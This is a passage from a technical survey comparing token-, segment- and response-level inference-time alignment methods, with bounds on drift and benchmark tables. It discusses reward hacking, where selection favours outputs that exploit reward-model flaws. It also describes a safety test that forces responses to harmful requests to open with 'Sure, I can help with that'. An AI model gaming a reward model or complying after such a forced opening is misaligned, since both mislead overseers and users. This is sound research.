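A punctuation rule could use a better sentence splitter that recognises "no." as an abbreviation, but this wouldn't help with program code or a long list without full stops, where a segment could continue until the response ends. Fixed-length segments avoid this problem, but their boundaries don't depend on the content.

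The argument for using entropy is that models tend to be confident within a phrase and uncertain about how the next one starts. Li and colleagues justify choosing entropy over two other measures of uncertainty with a single example sentence, in which entropy was high at only a few points. This is weak evidence, because a model can also be uncertain about a detail in the middle of a phrase, as it is with the parcel number.

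Rules that produce segments of different lengths also make candidates harder to compare, because scores tend to rise with length. CARDS sets a different target score for each length, but a blockwise search with an ordinary reward model is safer with segments of equal length.

### Spending more on the opening

The blockwise methods so far generate the same number of candidates for every block. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, vary the number while keeping the total fixed. With 12 candidates for four blocks, a uniform schedule uses 3, 3, 3 and 3, and a decaying one uses 6, 3, 2 and 1. Apart from rounding, the decaying schedule multiplies the number by a constant γ < 1 from one block to the next:

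$$\alpha_i=\alpha_1\gamma^{\,i-1},\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i=TK$$

Here α<sub>i</sub> is the number of candidates for block *i*, *K* is the number of blocks and *T* is the average number of candidates per block. The method keeps the candidate with the highest reward for each block.

The argument for starting with more candidates is that the opening often determines the rest. Quamar and colleagues give the example of a pep talk for a teenager who feels worthless and wants to leave school. The uniform search chooses from three openings and begins with "School feels useless now". The decaying search has six and finds "I'm proud you spoke up", which leads to a better talk. Similarly, when a request is dangerous, an opening that declines to help usually leads to a refusal.

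They acknowledge that the best schedule depends on the task. A story may depend on a late plot twist, and a program on its final return statement. For such tasks, they also define a growing schedule, which puts more candidates at the end.

In a simple model, the decaying schedule beats the uniform one only if the first block's contribution to the final reward varies more than about 2.7 times as much as each later block's. This assumes that each block adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the reward and that the scorer ranks blocks perfectly. On average, the best of six draws is then 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three is 0.85 above, and the best of two is 0.56 above, while a single draw gains nothing. If all four blocks vary equally, the uniform schedule gains 3.4 standard deviations in total and the decaying one gains 2.7.

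That is plausible for refusals, where the opening can determine the whole reply, but less so for instructions in which every step matters. Early segments are also the hardest to score accurately, because most of the response hasn't been written yet. A decaying schedule therefore puts most of its candidates where the scorer is likely to be least reliable.

Quamar and colleagues apply the same idea to beam search by varying the number of prefixes that survive each block. If *k*<sub>i</sub> prefixes survive block *i*, the base model writes *k*<sub>i</sub> continuations of each of the *k*<sub>i−1</sub> prefixes that survived the previous block, so block *i* needs *k*<sub>i−1</sub>*k*<sub>i</sub> candidates. Widths of 3, 3, 3 and 3 need 30 candidate blocks, while 6, 3, 2 and 1 need 32. Schedules with the same sum no longer take the same amount of work, so the budget has to count candidate blocks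 rather than add up the widths.

### How a segment search goes wrong

None of these methods rewrites a segment once it is part of a prefix. In the CARDS trace, every later segment has to build on the guess that the parcel left the depot this morning. Blockwise Controlled Decoding and STARS have the same weakness because they also follow a single prefix. Beam search can recover, but only while it is still keeping a prefix without the mistake.

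Such alternatives disappear quickly. In the example with *W* = 2, both surviving candidates ask for the order number, so if asking was a mistake, the search can no longer avoid it. Alternatives disappear even without a strong preference for one opening. Suppose *W* = 4, *K* = 4 and *L* = 5, and the scores are random, so the search keeps 4 of its 16 candidates by chance in every round. After many rounds, its four prefixes will on average be identical except for about their last 37 tokens. With real scores, alternatives usually disappear faster, because continuations of the same prefix tend to score alike.

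TreeBoN's larger pool and fewer rounds preserve more variety. If scores were random, about 17 of its 128 original openings would still have descendants among the final responses. *W* and *L* therefore affect how long a search can put off choosing among openings, even when the number of candidates per round stays the same.

Rejection methods can get stuck for a different reason. Li and colleagues use the same final target *r*\* for every prompt and set it slightly above the average reward that ARGS achieved. But scores aren't comparable between prompts, so a target of 8.5 might be easy to reach for one prompt and impossible for another. CARDS then accepts nearly everything on the easy prompt, barely changing the base model's output, and keeps rejecting segments on the hard one. Including *r*(*x*) in the starting value compensates for this early in the response, but the effect fades as τ(*t*)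 approaches *r*\*.

If every available segment scores 3 points below the target, CARDS needs about 73 attempts per segment at β = 0.7. With a strict threshold, it would never finish. Such low scores are more likely after a poor segment has been accepted by luck. The reward model scores the whole prefix each time, so that segment can lower every later score while the target continues to rise.

The published algorithms for CARDS and STARS do not limit the number of attempts. Quamar and colleagues describe the usual safeguard, which is to stop after *T* attempts and accept the best candidate so far. This guarantees that the search ends, but on prompts where no segment comes near the target, the method becomes a blockwise best-of-*T* search and the target has no effect.

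Even when a rejection method finishes, its running time is hard to predict. A response with ten segments takes about 17 attempts on average if each attempt has a 60% chance of acceptance, and about 200 if each has a 5% chance. Blockwise and beam searches have a known maximum running time because the number of candidates in each round is fixed. Qiu and colleagues had to run CARDS and measure its average token use before they could choose a matching budget for best-of-n and TreeBoN. CARDS used about 3,000 tokens per prompt on average for responses of up to 192 tokens.

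Generating several segments at once and accepting the first one that passes would reduce the wait. If each has a 25% chance of passing, a group of four contains an acceptable segment 68% of the time. But the base model then also generates segments that go unused, which offsets some of the savings from stopping early.

Finally, a search can't choose text that the base model doesn't sample. If a suitable opening has a 1% chance of appearing, 20 samples contain it only 18% of the time. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* addresses this by inserting tokens that the base model might not have chosen. Where the base model's next-token entropy is high, the method uses the reward model's gradient to find a token that should raise the reward. The base model then continues from that token to the next high-entropy position. The method tries several insertions for each segment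 and keeps the version with the highest reward. It needs access to the reward model's weights, and it intervenes at only a few positions because the gradients can be noisy.

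## How segment length changes the samples needed and the drift from the base model

Segment search with four candidates for each of eight segments generates as many tokens as best-of-4 on complete responses, but makes eight choices instead of one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses a simplified model to calculate how much the extra choices help.

### A model with independent symbols

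In this model, a response is a string of *m* symbols, which stand in for tokens. The base model draws each symbol independently from the same distribution. Each symbol has its own reward between 0 and 1, and the reward of the string is the average:

$$r(y)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}r(y_i)$$

The paper acknowledges that real language models fit neither assumption, but the assumptions make exact answers possible.

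With exact sampling, it makes no difference whether a method works by symbol or by block. The target π\* multiplies the base model's probability by exp(*r*/β), and because *r* is an average, this factor splits into one factor per symbol:

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\prod_{i=1}^{m}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y_i)}{m\beta}\Big)$$

Drawing a whole string from π\* is therefore the same as drawing each symbol from its own reweighted distribution, so both give the same reward and the same KL divergence.

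Best-of-n generally only approximates π\*, and it becomes much less efficient as blocks get longer. Suppose each symbol is worth 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the base model averages 0.5. Best-of-2 on each symbol gives a 0 only when both draws are 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 0.75. In this two-valued case it matches π\* exactly (at *m*β ≈ 0.91), so no method can average 0.75 with less drift.

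Choosing between whole blocks works much less well:

| Symbols per block | Average reward with best-of-2 | Chance that a random block reaches 0.75 | Average draws to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 31% | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 2.1% | 48 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 3 in 10 million | 3.5 million |

Good and bad symbols mostly cancel out in a long block, so nearly all long blocks average close to 0.5. The standard deviation of the average is 0.11 for 20 symbols and 0.05 for 100. An average of 0.75 is therefore 2.2 standard deviations above the mean for 20 symbols and 5 for 100.

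The general result takes three steps:

1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, puts the chance that a block beats the mean by ε or more at no higher than exp(−2*m*ε²).
2. The chance that at least one of *n* blocks does so is at most *n* times as large.
3. For an even chance of success, *n* must therefore be at least ½ exp(2*m*ε²).

The number of samples needed for a fixed gain therefore grows exponentially with block length. The paper writes this number as *e*<sup>O(mε²)</sup>, which normally denotes an upper bound, but its argument gives a lower bound. For a gain of 0.25 in a block of 100, the lower bound is about 134,000 samples, while an even chance of reaching that gain actually takes about 2.5 million.

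If each symbol is worth 0 or 1 and the base model averages μ, choosing by symbol gives an average of 1 − (1 − μ)<sup>n</sup>, which doesn't depend on *m*. This works because choices at different positions combine. For example, 40 draws give two candidates at each of 20 positions, which can form 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, different strings. Choosing the better symbol at each position finds the best of them.

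The paper also proposes soft best-of-n, which picks one of the *n* candidates at random with probability proportional to exp(*r*/β). Its output approaches π\* as *n* grows, but slowly for long blocks. In the 0/1 example, at the setting where π\* averages 0.75, the paper's general bound on the KL divergence from π\* to the output becomes

$$\log\Big(1+\frac{1.25^{\,m}-1}{n}\Big)$$

To guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), *n* must be about 800 for a block of 20 symbols and about 47 billion for a block of 100. When symbols are chosen one at a time, 50 candidates per symbol are enough for a sequence of 20, and 250 per symbol are enough for a sequence of 100. The paper's separate formula for blocks has (1.25 − 1)<sup>m</sup> instead of 1.25<sup>m</sup> − 1, which can't be right because it would make the base model (*n* = 1) almost identical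 to π\*.

### Long blocks cost samples, not necessarily reward

Longer blocks don't necessarily worsen the trade-off between reward and drift. Under the same two assumptions, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that, as blocks get longer, best-of-n with *n* = *e*<sup>mδ</sup> approaches the highest average reward possible for a KL divergence of *m*δ.

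The 0/1 example shows this even with short blocks. Best-of-55 on blocks of 20 symbols averages a reward of 0.75, the same as best-of-2 on each symbol. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most 3.0 nats, compared with 2.6 for the symbol method, which is the lowest possible for that reward. The drift is similar, but the block method generates 1,100 symbols per block instead of 40.

### A bound on the drift

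*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) bounds the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model. A response's rank *u* is the share of the base model's responses that score lower. If no two responses tie and each is very unlikely, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at rank *u* by *nu*<sup>n−1</sup>. The average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Earlier papers used this formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound.

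For blockwise best-of-n, the log-probability ratios of successive blocks add up, so the bound for the whole response is the expected number of blocks times the bound for one choice:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big\lceil\frac{|y|}{B}\Big\rceil\Big]\Big(\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}\Big)$$

Here |*y*| is the length of the response and *B* the length of a block. With *n* = 4, each choice contributes at most 0.64 nats. The bound for a 256-token response is therefore 0.64 nats with best-of-4 on the whole response, 5.1 nats with eight blocks of 32 tokens, and 163 nats with 256 blocks of one token.

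All three methods draw 1,024 tokens. Choosing among whole responses would require an *n* of about 440 to reach a bound of 5.1 nats, which takes 110 times as many tokens.

These are upper bounds, and they are much looser for tokens than for whole responses. A base model rarely generates the same long response twice, so 0.64 is nearly exact for best-of-4. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap between the bound and the actual drift is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. If that probability is one in a million, the gap is at most 0.000024 nats.

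Single-token candidates often repeat, which leaves fewer distinct options. For a fair 0/1 symbol, best-of-4 drifts by 0.46 nats, below the bound of 0.64, and the drift can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, for any *n*. Suppose the base model gives "delay" a probability of 0.97 after "I am sorry about the", and a single higher-scoring token has the other 0.03. Best-of-4 then drifts by only 0.07 nats at that step. Language models give one token most of the probability at many positions, so the actual drift over 256 tokens could be far below the bound of 163 nats. A chart that plots reward against this bound instead of the measured divergence can make short segments look worse than they are.

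The bound also assumes that the candidates are random draws from the base model. ARGS instead compares *k* different tokens, so its greedy version can choose a token whose probability under the base model is 0.001, which adds 6.9 nats of drift in a single step.

### When more selection makes responses worse

The candidate that a reward model scores highest often has an inflated score. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under certain conditions, the true quality of best-of-n responses rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once as *n* grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports experiments in which the quality of standard best-of-n responses rises and then falls.

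An imperfect reward model doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model whose scores are all off by the same constant. It still ranks responses correctly, so selecting more strongly does no harm. In a blockwise search that follows one prefix, an error shared by all continuations of that prefix is harmless for the same reason. The same error could still lead to wrong choices in a beam search, which compares continuations of different prefixes, or in CARDS, which compares scores with a target.

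The dangerous errors are rare responses with very high scores. Suppose 1% of responses are worthless but contain a flaw that earns the top score. The reward model ranks the rest correctly, and their true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average true quality with best-of-n is then

$$0.99^{\,n}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}$$

This is 0.50 for *n* = 1, 0.77 for *n* = 4, 0.82 for *n* = 10 and 0.36 for *n* = 100. As *n* grows, the search at first mostly finds better responses, but eventually it nearly always finds a flawed one.

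Khalaf and colleagues analyse choices between complete responses, but a similar calculation suggests what happens with segments. Suppose a response has eight segments, each with a 1% chance of containing a flaw that raises the score more than any real difference in quality. With four candidates per choice, the final response contains a flaw 28% of the time, whether selection is by segment or by whole response.

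With 100 candidates, selecting by segment picks a flawed candidate 63% of the time at each step, so about five of the eight segments are flawed. Best-of-100 on whole responses also nearly always picks a flawed response, but usually one with a single flawed segment, because only about one response in 370 has two or more. Shorter segments let a search combine many features that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

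Several methods try to limit this. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a penalty from the scores of responses that look unusual, and reports steady improvement as *n* grows. Khalaf and colleagues choose *n* using a set of responses with both reward-model scores and true scores. A value of *n* tuned for whole responses may be too high for segments, because the search applies it at every segment.

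### Matching drift or computation

Using the same *n* for segments and whole responses matches the number of tokens the base model generates, but not the drift from the base model. If the segment method earns a higher score, it may be making better choices, or it may only have optimized harder for the reward model. Comparing the methods at the same KL divergence separates these explanations, while comparing them at the same computation shows what a user gets for that amount of computation.

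Methods can rank differently when compared at equal computation than at equal drift. Beirami and colleagues analyse a whole-response relative of CARDS that generates responses until one reaches a set score. If a quarter of responses reach that score, it needs four attempts on average. As judged by the reward model, its responses beat the base model's 87.5% of the time, compared with 80% for best-of-4, so it does better for the same average computation. But it drifts by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4. Best-of-9 wins 90% of the time with a drift of 1.31 nats, so best-of-n does better for a given drift.

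A high win rate can also come with a small gain in reward. In the 0/1 model with blocks of 100, best-of-4 wins nearly 80% of comparisons with the base model but raises the average reward only from 0.50 to 0.55.

### When tokens depend on each other and rewards don't add up

The bound on drift does not rely on either assumption of the additive model. It also holds no matter how inaccurate the prefix scores are, because it depends only on the number of choices and on *n*. The number of samples that short segments save is less certain.

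Real tokens depend on the ones before them. In an extreme case, all 20 symbols in a block copy the first, so the block scores either 0 or 1, and best-of-2 on whole blocks averages 0.75, the same as on single symbols. If the 20 symbols form four independent groups of five identical symbols, the block behaves like one with four symbols. The result therefore depends on how many parts of the response vary independently, not how many tokens it has. When the first sentence of a reply determines whether it is a refusal, later choices may add little variation.

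Real rewards also don't have to be averages. If a base model solves a problem 30% of the time and the scorer can identify correct solutions, best-of-4 returns a correct one 76% of the time, whether solutions are 20 or 2,000 tokens long. The exponential penalty for long blocks doesn't apply here, because it comes from averaging many independent rewards.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) shows that working in small steps can still save an exponential amount of computation without either assumption. The comparison assumes a method that has the exact averages needed to sample from π\* one step at a time. The computation this method needs depends on the largest factor by which π\* raises the probability of a single step, while the computation for rejection sampling on whole responses depends on the largest factor for a complete response.

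In the 0/1 example, π\* raises the probability of a 1 from 0.5 to 0.75, a factor of 1.5. For 20 symbols, the largest factor is 1.5<sup>20</sup>, or about 3,300. Rejection sampling therefore takes about 3,300 complete strings on average, compared with about 30 symbol draws when sampling one symbol at a time. The difference is smaller if π\* changes the probabilities at only a few steps. Practical methods also have to estimate the averages.

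### When prefix scores are wrong

Rohatgi and colleagues show that a small flaw in those estimates can reverse the comparison. They use the same 0/1 symbols with a scorer that leaves the newest symbol out of a prefix's score. All candidates for the next symbol then get the same score, so choosing one symbol at a time does no better than the base model's 0.5. Best-of-55 on a block of 20 still averages about 0.74, because the score leaves out only the block's last symbol.

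Errors can also build up over many steps. In another example, the base model picks each of three letters, a, b and c, with equal probability, and a response is correct if it contains no c. If the scorer overrates every prefix that ends in a by 10%, sampling by letter picks a about 52% of the time instead of 50%. Every response is still correct, but the distribution moves further from π\* as responses get longer. After one letter, 2% of the probability would have to move to other responses to match π\*, and after 256 letters, about 30% would. With blocks of 32, the error affects only the last letter of each block, and the figure after 256 letters is about 5%.

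A wrong scorer's errors don't build up if its scores are the exact averages for some other reward, because the method then samples correctly, though from the wrong target. The log-probability ratio that Zhou and colleagues use meets this condition if the untuned model in the ratio also writes the response, but in their search a different model usually writes it.

Quamar and colleagues are more optimistic about trained scorers. They report a positive correlation between the scores of partial and complete responses, but this doesn't show that the scorer ranks continuations of the same prefix well, and neither does the similar result for CARDS.

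Rohatgi and colleagues propose backtracking as a remedy. At each step, their method, VGB, can add a token or block, or remove the last one. The probability of removal depends on the current prefix's score relative to the scores of its possible extensions. A scorer that detects a bad choice only after it is made can therefore still help, because the low score makes the method more likely to undo that choice. If the final reward is exact and the prefix scores are wrong by at most a constant factor, the distribution of finished responses converges to π\*. However, the method is slow, with the number of steps in the guarantee growing roughly with the square of the response's length.

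## Measured comparisons of token, segment and response selection

In theory, shorter segments need fewer samples to reach a given reward, but they rely more on scores for unfinished text. Which effect is larger depends on the model and the scorer. The most informative experiments vary only segment length.

### Changing only the segment length

Mudgal and colleagues varied the block length in Controlled Decoding. The base model was PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and the prefix scorer was a fine-tuned copy of it. A larger PaLM 2 model judged whether the guided responses were more helpful and harmless than the base model's. At the same KL divergence, responses generated with shorter blocks generally won less often. Mudgal and colleagues stopped at 32 tokens per block because they expected longer blocks to lose their efficiency advantage over best-of-n.

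Some of this result may come from how they estimated drift. For blocks, they used the upper bound, which is loosest when blocks are very short. The same bias makes their comparison with token-level guidance more convincing. They measured the drift of token-level guidance directly, so blockwise selection won even though only its drift was overstated.

How blockwise selection compared with best-of-n depended on the reward. When the reward was response length, selecting from six candidates per block achieved about the same length and divergence as best-of-50 with about an eighth of the generated tokens. Blockwise selection did worse than best-of-n on helpfulness and harmlessness, and on summaries of Reddit posts. However, best-of-n also used a more accurate scorer, so these tests changed both the scorer and the unit of selection.

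In two other tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise selection matched best-of-n. One used PaLM 2-XS as the base model without retraining the prefix scorer. The other used a DPO-trained base model and four candidates for each method. When quality and the number of candidates are equal, blockwise selection still lets a user start reading sooner, after the first block. Mudgal and colleagues give no run times.

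Quamar and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison in their tests of Adaptive Blockwise Search. Their uniform schedule draws 30 candidates for each of four 32-token blocks, while best-of-30 draws 30 complete responses of 128 tokens. Both generate 3,840 tokens and use the same reward model, so only the segment length differs. For mathematics, the blocks have 64 tokens and the responses 256. GPT-4.1 compared the guided responses with unguided ones on 300 prompts per task. Averaged over eight models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the win rates were:

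| Task | Best-of-30 | Uniform blocks | Decaying schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (harmlessness) | 70.5% | 75.4% | 76.9% |
| HarmfulQA (harmlessness) | 79.1% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| IMDb (positive film reviews) | 80.8% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 55.1% | 62.8% | 64.4% |

Uniform blocks beat best-of-30 in 27 of the 32 combinations of model and task. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so some individual differences could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is hard to explain by chance. Most of the gain came from selecting by block. Moving candidates to the early blocks added only 1.2 to 1.6 points.

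Quamar and colleagues justify the decaying schedule by measuring how much the reward model's scores vary between candidates. On 50 HH-RLHF prompts, the variance fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second, and by more than 75% by the fourth. Candidates therefore differ most at the start of the response, at least by the reward model's scores.

The results for STARS, which accepts or rejects one block at a time, less clearly favour segments. Across six models, Quamar and colleagues report win rates up to 14.9 points above supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, and up to 4.3 points above DPO. Against best-of-n, they describe STARS only as "highly competitive". This may be because STARS accepts a block as soon as it passes the test, even if another candidate would have scored higher.

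### Rejecting segments or whole responses

CARDS applies its acceptance test to segments, while ordinary rejection sampling applies a similar test to complete responses. Two sets of experiments comparing the methods had different results.

Li and colleagues used two 7-billion-parameter models, each with a reward model of the same size. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model with 8 billion parameters. Both used HH-RLHF prompts and asked a large language model to rate each response from 1 to 10. The table gives the average rating and the minutes needed for 100 responses:

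| | Llama 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| ARGS candidates per token | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| *n* in best-of-n | 20 | 20 | 64 |
| **No guidance** | 5.26 | 7.05 | 8.03 |
| **ARGS** (token) | 5.82, 239 min | 7.57, 244 min | 8.12, 212 min |
| **CARDS** (segment) | 6.28, 76 min | 7.65, 48 min | 8.41, 92 min |
| **TreeBoN** (segment) | 6.05, 96 min | 7.58, 63 min | – |
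| **Chunk-level beam search** (segment) | – | – | 8.39, 327 min |
| **Rejection sampling** (response) | 5.79, 224 min | 7.49, 176 min | 8.57, 100 min |
| **Best-of-n** (response) | 5.80, 235 min | 7.45, 237 min | 8.67, 201 min |

Scores in different columns aren't comparable, because the judges and base models differ. The chunk-level beam search kept six prefixes and sampled six 30-token continuations of each. It ranked the continuations with the reward model, whereas the original method uses a log-probability ratio.

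In the tests by Li and colleagues, CARDS scored highest and took the least time. With Llama, it took 68% less time than best-of-20, and with Mistral, 80% less, consistent with their claimed reduction of about 70%. With the newer model, ordinary rejection sampling scored higher than CARDS and took only 8% longer. Best-of-64 scored highest in the table but took more than twice as long as either method.

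The difference may come from how often a complete response passes the test. With Llama 7B, rejection sampling made an average of 19.95 attempts per prompt, presumably with a limit of 20, so it almost never found a response that met the target and was in effect best-of-20. With Llama 3.1, it took half as long as best-of-64, which suggests it often stopped early. If the base model regularly generates complete responses that pass, building a response from accepted segments saves much less time.

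When Li and colleagues ended CARDS's segments at full stops instead, Claude 3's rating rose from 8.12 to 8.19, and GPT-4's also rose slightly. These gains may come from the better stopping points, the extra base-model passes or both.

The claim that CARDS wins or ties more than 90% of the time holds against only some opponents. Averaged over GPT-4 and Claude 3 as judges, its win-or-tie rate passed 90% in four of ten comparisons. With Llama 7B, the rate was 97.5% against the unguided model but 71.5% against ARGS and 62% against PPO. A win-or-tie rate can also make a small difference look large. With Mistral, CARDS won or tied against ARGS 98.5% of the time, although GPT-4's average ratings for the two methods differed by only 0.08.

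### Harmful requests and reasoning problems

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* also tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on safety and reasoning. In the safety test, each response to a harmful request had to begin with "Sure, I can help with that." Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, then checked whether the model went on to write harmful text. The reasoning tests used multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and the harder MMLU-Pro. The paper's own method, GGRO, inserts tokens chosen with the reward model's gradient.

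| Method | Unit | Harmful responses | ARC-Challenge accuracy | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Minutes per 100 MMLU-Pro answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 54.0% | 84.0% | 44.1% | – |
| ARGS | Token | 43.1% | 92.0% | 51.4% | 1,455 |
| Chunk-level beam search | Segment | 34.9% | 90.5% | 51.2% | 1,860 |
| CARDS | Segment | 35.6% | 91.8% | 50.3% | 528 |
| Rejection sampling | Response | 47.1% | 92.3% | 53.2% | 567 |
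| Best-of-64 | Response | 34.3% | 92.8% | 52.5% | 1,293 |
| GGRO | Segment, with inserted tokens | 26.2% | 94.3% | 54.0% | 367 |

Segment selection showed its clearest advantage in the safety test, where CARDS produced harmful text much less often than ordinary rejection sampling and almost as rarely as best-of-64. The model tends to comply after the forced opening. A segment method can recover by accepting one segment that turns towards a refusal, whereas whole-response rejection works only if the model happens to write a complete refusal.

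The methods that improved safety did so without refusing more harmless questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that can sound dangerous, the unguided model refused 6.0%, CARDS 4.4%, chunk-level beam search 1.6% and best-of-64 0.4%.

On MMLU-Pro, both response-level methods were slightly more accurate than CARDS and chunk-level beam search. A complete answer includes the conclusion, so its score can reflect the result as well as the opening steps. The differences are small, though. The test had only 210 questions, and the four methods had standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.9 points across four runs.

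GGRO can insert tokens that the base model would rarely sample, so its lead doesn't show that selecting by segment is better. A version without the gradients tests this more directly by drawing up to eight candidates for each segment from the base model and keeping the best. It scored 93.0% on ARC-Challenge and 52.9% on MMLU-Pro, about the same as best-of-64, while generating far less text. It did slightly worse on safety, with 38.0% harmful responses.

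For reasoning, 64 may also be too large a value of *n* in best-of-*n* sampling. On MMLU-Pro validation questions, accuracy rose and then fell as *n* increased from 2 to 48, while the reward kept rising. A smaller *n* might therefore have been faster and more accurate, which would narrow or reverse some of the gaps in the table.

The pattern was similar with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and a 3-billion-parameter reward model. CARDS produced fewer harmful responses than best-of-64 (60.5% against 65.9%), but it scored lower on helpfulness (7.71 against 8.11) and MMLU-Pro (40.1% against 44.2%). ARGS nearly matched best-of-64 on helpfulness, at 8.09, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy of 37.3% was below the unguided model's 39.5%.

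### What the run times measure

Li and colleagues' reported times suggest that best-of-20 generated its candidates one after another, because it took about 55 milliseconds per base-model pass, the same as CARDS. If it had generated them in a single batch at the same speed per pass, it would have taken about 7 seconds per response instead of 141. CARDS took 45 seconds. The reported saving from CARDS is therefore mainly in computation rather than waiting time.

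The Llama 3.1 tests ran best-of-64 in batches, but the 48-gigabyte graphics card limited each batch to eight HH-RLHF responses, so each prompt needed eight batches. Best-of-8 would need only one batch and should therefore take about 25 minutes per 100 responses, compared with 92 for CARDS, though quality would probably be lower.

In the safety test, CARDS used 29 gigabytes of memory and best-of-64 used 44. CARDS used less because it handles one candidate at a time, while best-of-64 ran in batches of 16.

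Inefficient code can also hide how the unit of selection affects speed. Chunk-level beam search draws 36 candidates per round, so it should generate 56% as many tokens as best-of-64, but on HH-RLHF it took 63% longer.

This may affect token-level search the most. ARGS took 143 seconds per response in the tests by Li and colleagues and 127 seconds with Llama 3.1, but less than 8 seconds in the GenARM experiments. More candidates per token, different hardware and the lack of a reward-model cache could all contribute to the gap. The long times for ARGS in the tables are therefore weak evidence that token-level selection has to be slow.

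### What the judges reward

A reward model overrates responses that it helped to select. With Mistral 7B, the reward model that guided CARDS gave its responses an average score of 12.49, compared with 5.05 for unguided responses. When Li and colleagues scored the same methods with the reward model they had paired with Llama, CARDS averaged 6.14 and unguided responses 6.05. ARGS fell from 8.85 with its own reward model to 2.05 with the other, far below the unguided responses. Both methods still did better than no guidance in GPT-4's evaluations, so the improvement was probably real, but the guiding reward model's scores exaggerated it.

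The results for Llama 7B were more consistent. The reward model from the Mistral tests scored CARDS at 3.89, ARGS at 2.94 and the unguided model at 1.58. It scored RAIN, in which the language model evaluates its own unfinished text, higher at 4.50, although GPT-4 had rated RAIN below CARDS.

Judges not used in the search also have preferences, particularly for longer answers. The instructions to GPT-4 and Gemini in the HH-RLHF tests listed "level of detail" among the things to rate. Mudgal and colleagues found that guiding a model towards helpfulness and harmlessness also made its responses longer. When they added a penalty to keep the length unchanged, the win rate fell. Part of the apparent gain in quality may therefore have come from the extra length.

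Length could also affect the mathematics results of Quamar and colleagues. GPT-4.1 was told that "a longer, more detailed response is strongly preferred" when both answers were correct. For three of the eight models, both best-of-30 and uniform blocks won less than half of their comparisons with unguided answers. With Pythia 6.9B, they won only 22% and 19%, respectively. A random choice among the base model's answers should win about half the time, so the reward model and GPT-4.1 must have preferred different kinds of answer.

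Blocks can have higher win rates without earning higher rewards. With DeepSeek 7B on HarmfulQA, best-of-30 had an average reward of 0.21 and uniform blocks 0.20, yet blocks won 87% of comparisons with unguided responses and best-of-30 only 78%. The blockwise responses were much more predictable to another language model, with a perplexity of 10.6 compared with 34.8. GPT-4.1's judgments may reflect some difference in the text that barely affected the reward score.

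For the two harmlessness datasets, Quamar and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to ignore helpfulness, so a short refusal could beat a useful answer to an innocent question. This weakens their claim that small models with Adaptive Blockwise Search outperform Llama 405B on HH-RLHF. The small models won 71% to 85% of those comparisons, but the wins don't show that their answers were more useful.

### Better token scorers and stronger base models

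ARGS is the only token-level method in the tables with run times, and it uses a reward model trained on complete responses. It does especially badly when that reward model is weak. Li and colleagues tested ARGS and CARDS with a 3-billion-parameter reward model guiding Llama 7B, and GPT-4 scored ARGS at 3.49 and CARDS at 5.48. ARGS also took nearly three times as long as CARDS. In their main experiment, the unguided model had scored 5.26.

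Reward models trained to score tokens, such as GenARM's, can close much of this gap. But training a scorer for prefixes isn't always enough, as the weak token-level results for Controlled Decoding show.

Many of the base models are also small and old by current standards. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and Pythia models that generated the guided responses have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Llama 405B was used only for comparison, without guidance.

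The newest of them, Qwen3-8B, wrote harmful text in 25% of cases without guidance in the same kind of safety test, less than half the rate of Llama 3.1 8B. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* reports 14% for best-of-64, 16% for rejection sampling, and 18% for both CARDS and chunk-level beam search. With only 100 prompts, the differences among these four methods are within sampling error. CARDS's large advantage over whole-response rejection with Llama 3.1 didn't reappear with Qwen3-8B.

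## Rewriting a whole draft in parallel

A guided search chooses among texts sampled from the base model and usually can't change a segment after keeping it. A rewriting method instead lets the base model finish its answer, then gives this draft to a second model to improve. If the second model writes token by token, the user waits for two complete responses in a row. DiffPO is designed to shorten the second wait by predicting many tokens at once and repeating the prediction until the text stops changing.

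### Jacobi decoding on four tokens

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each position, given the tokens before it. Kou, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *CLLMs*, write this as *n* equations for *n* unknown tokens. Parallel decoding, also called Jacobi decoding after a method for solving systems of equations, starts from a guess at all *n* tokens and updates every position from the previous guess:

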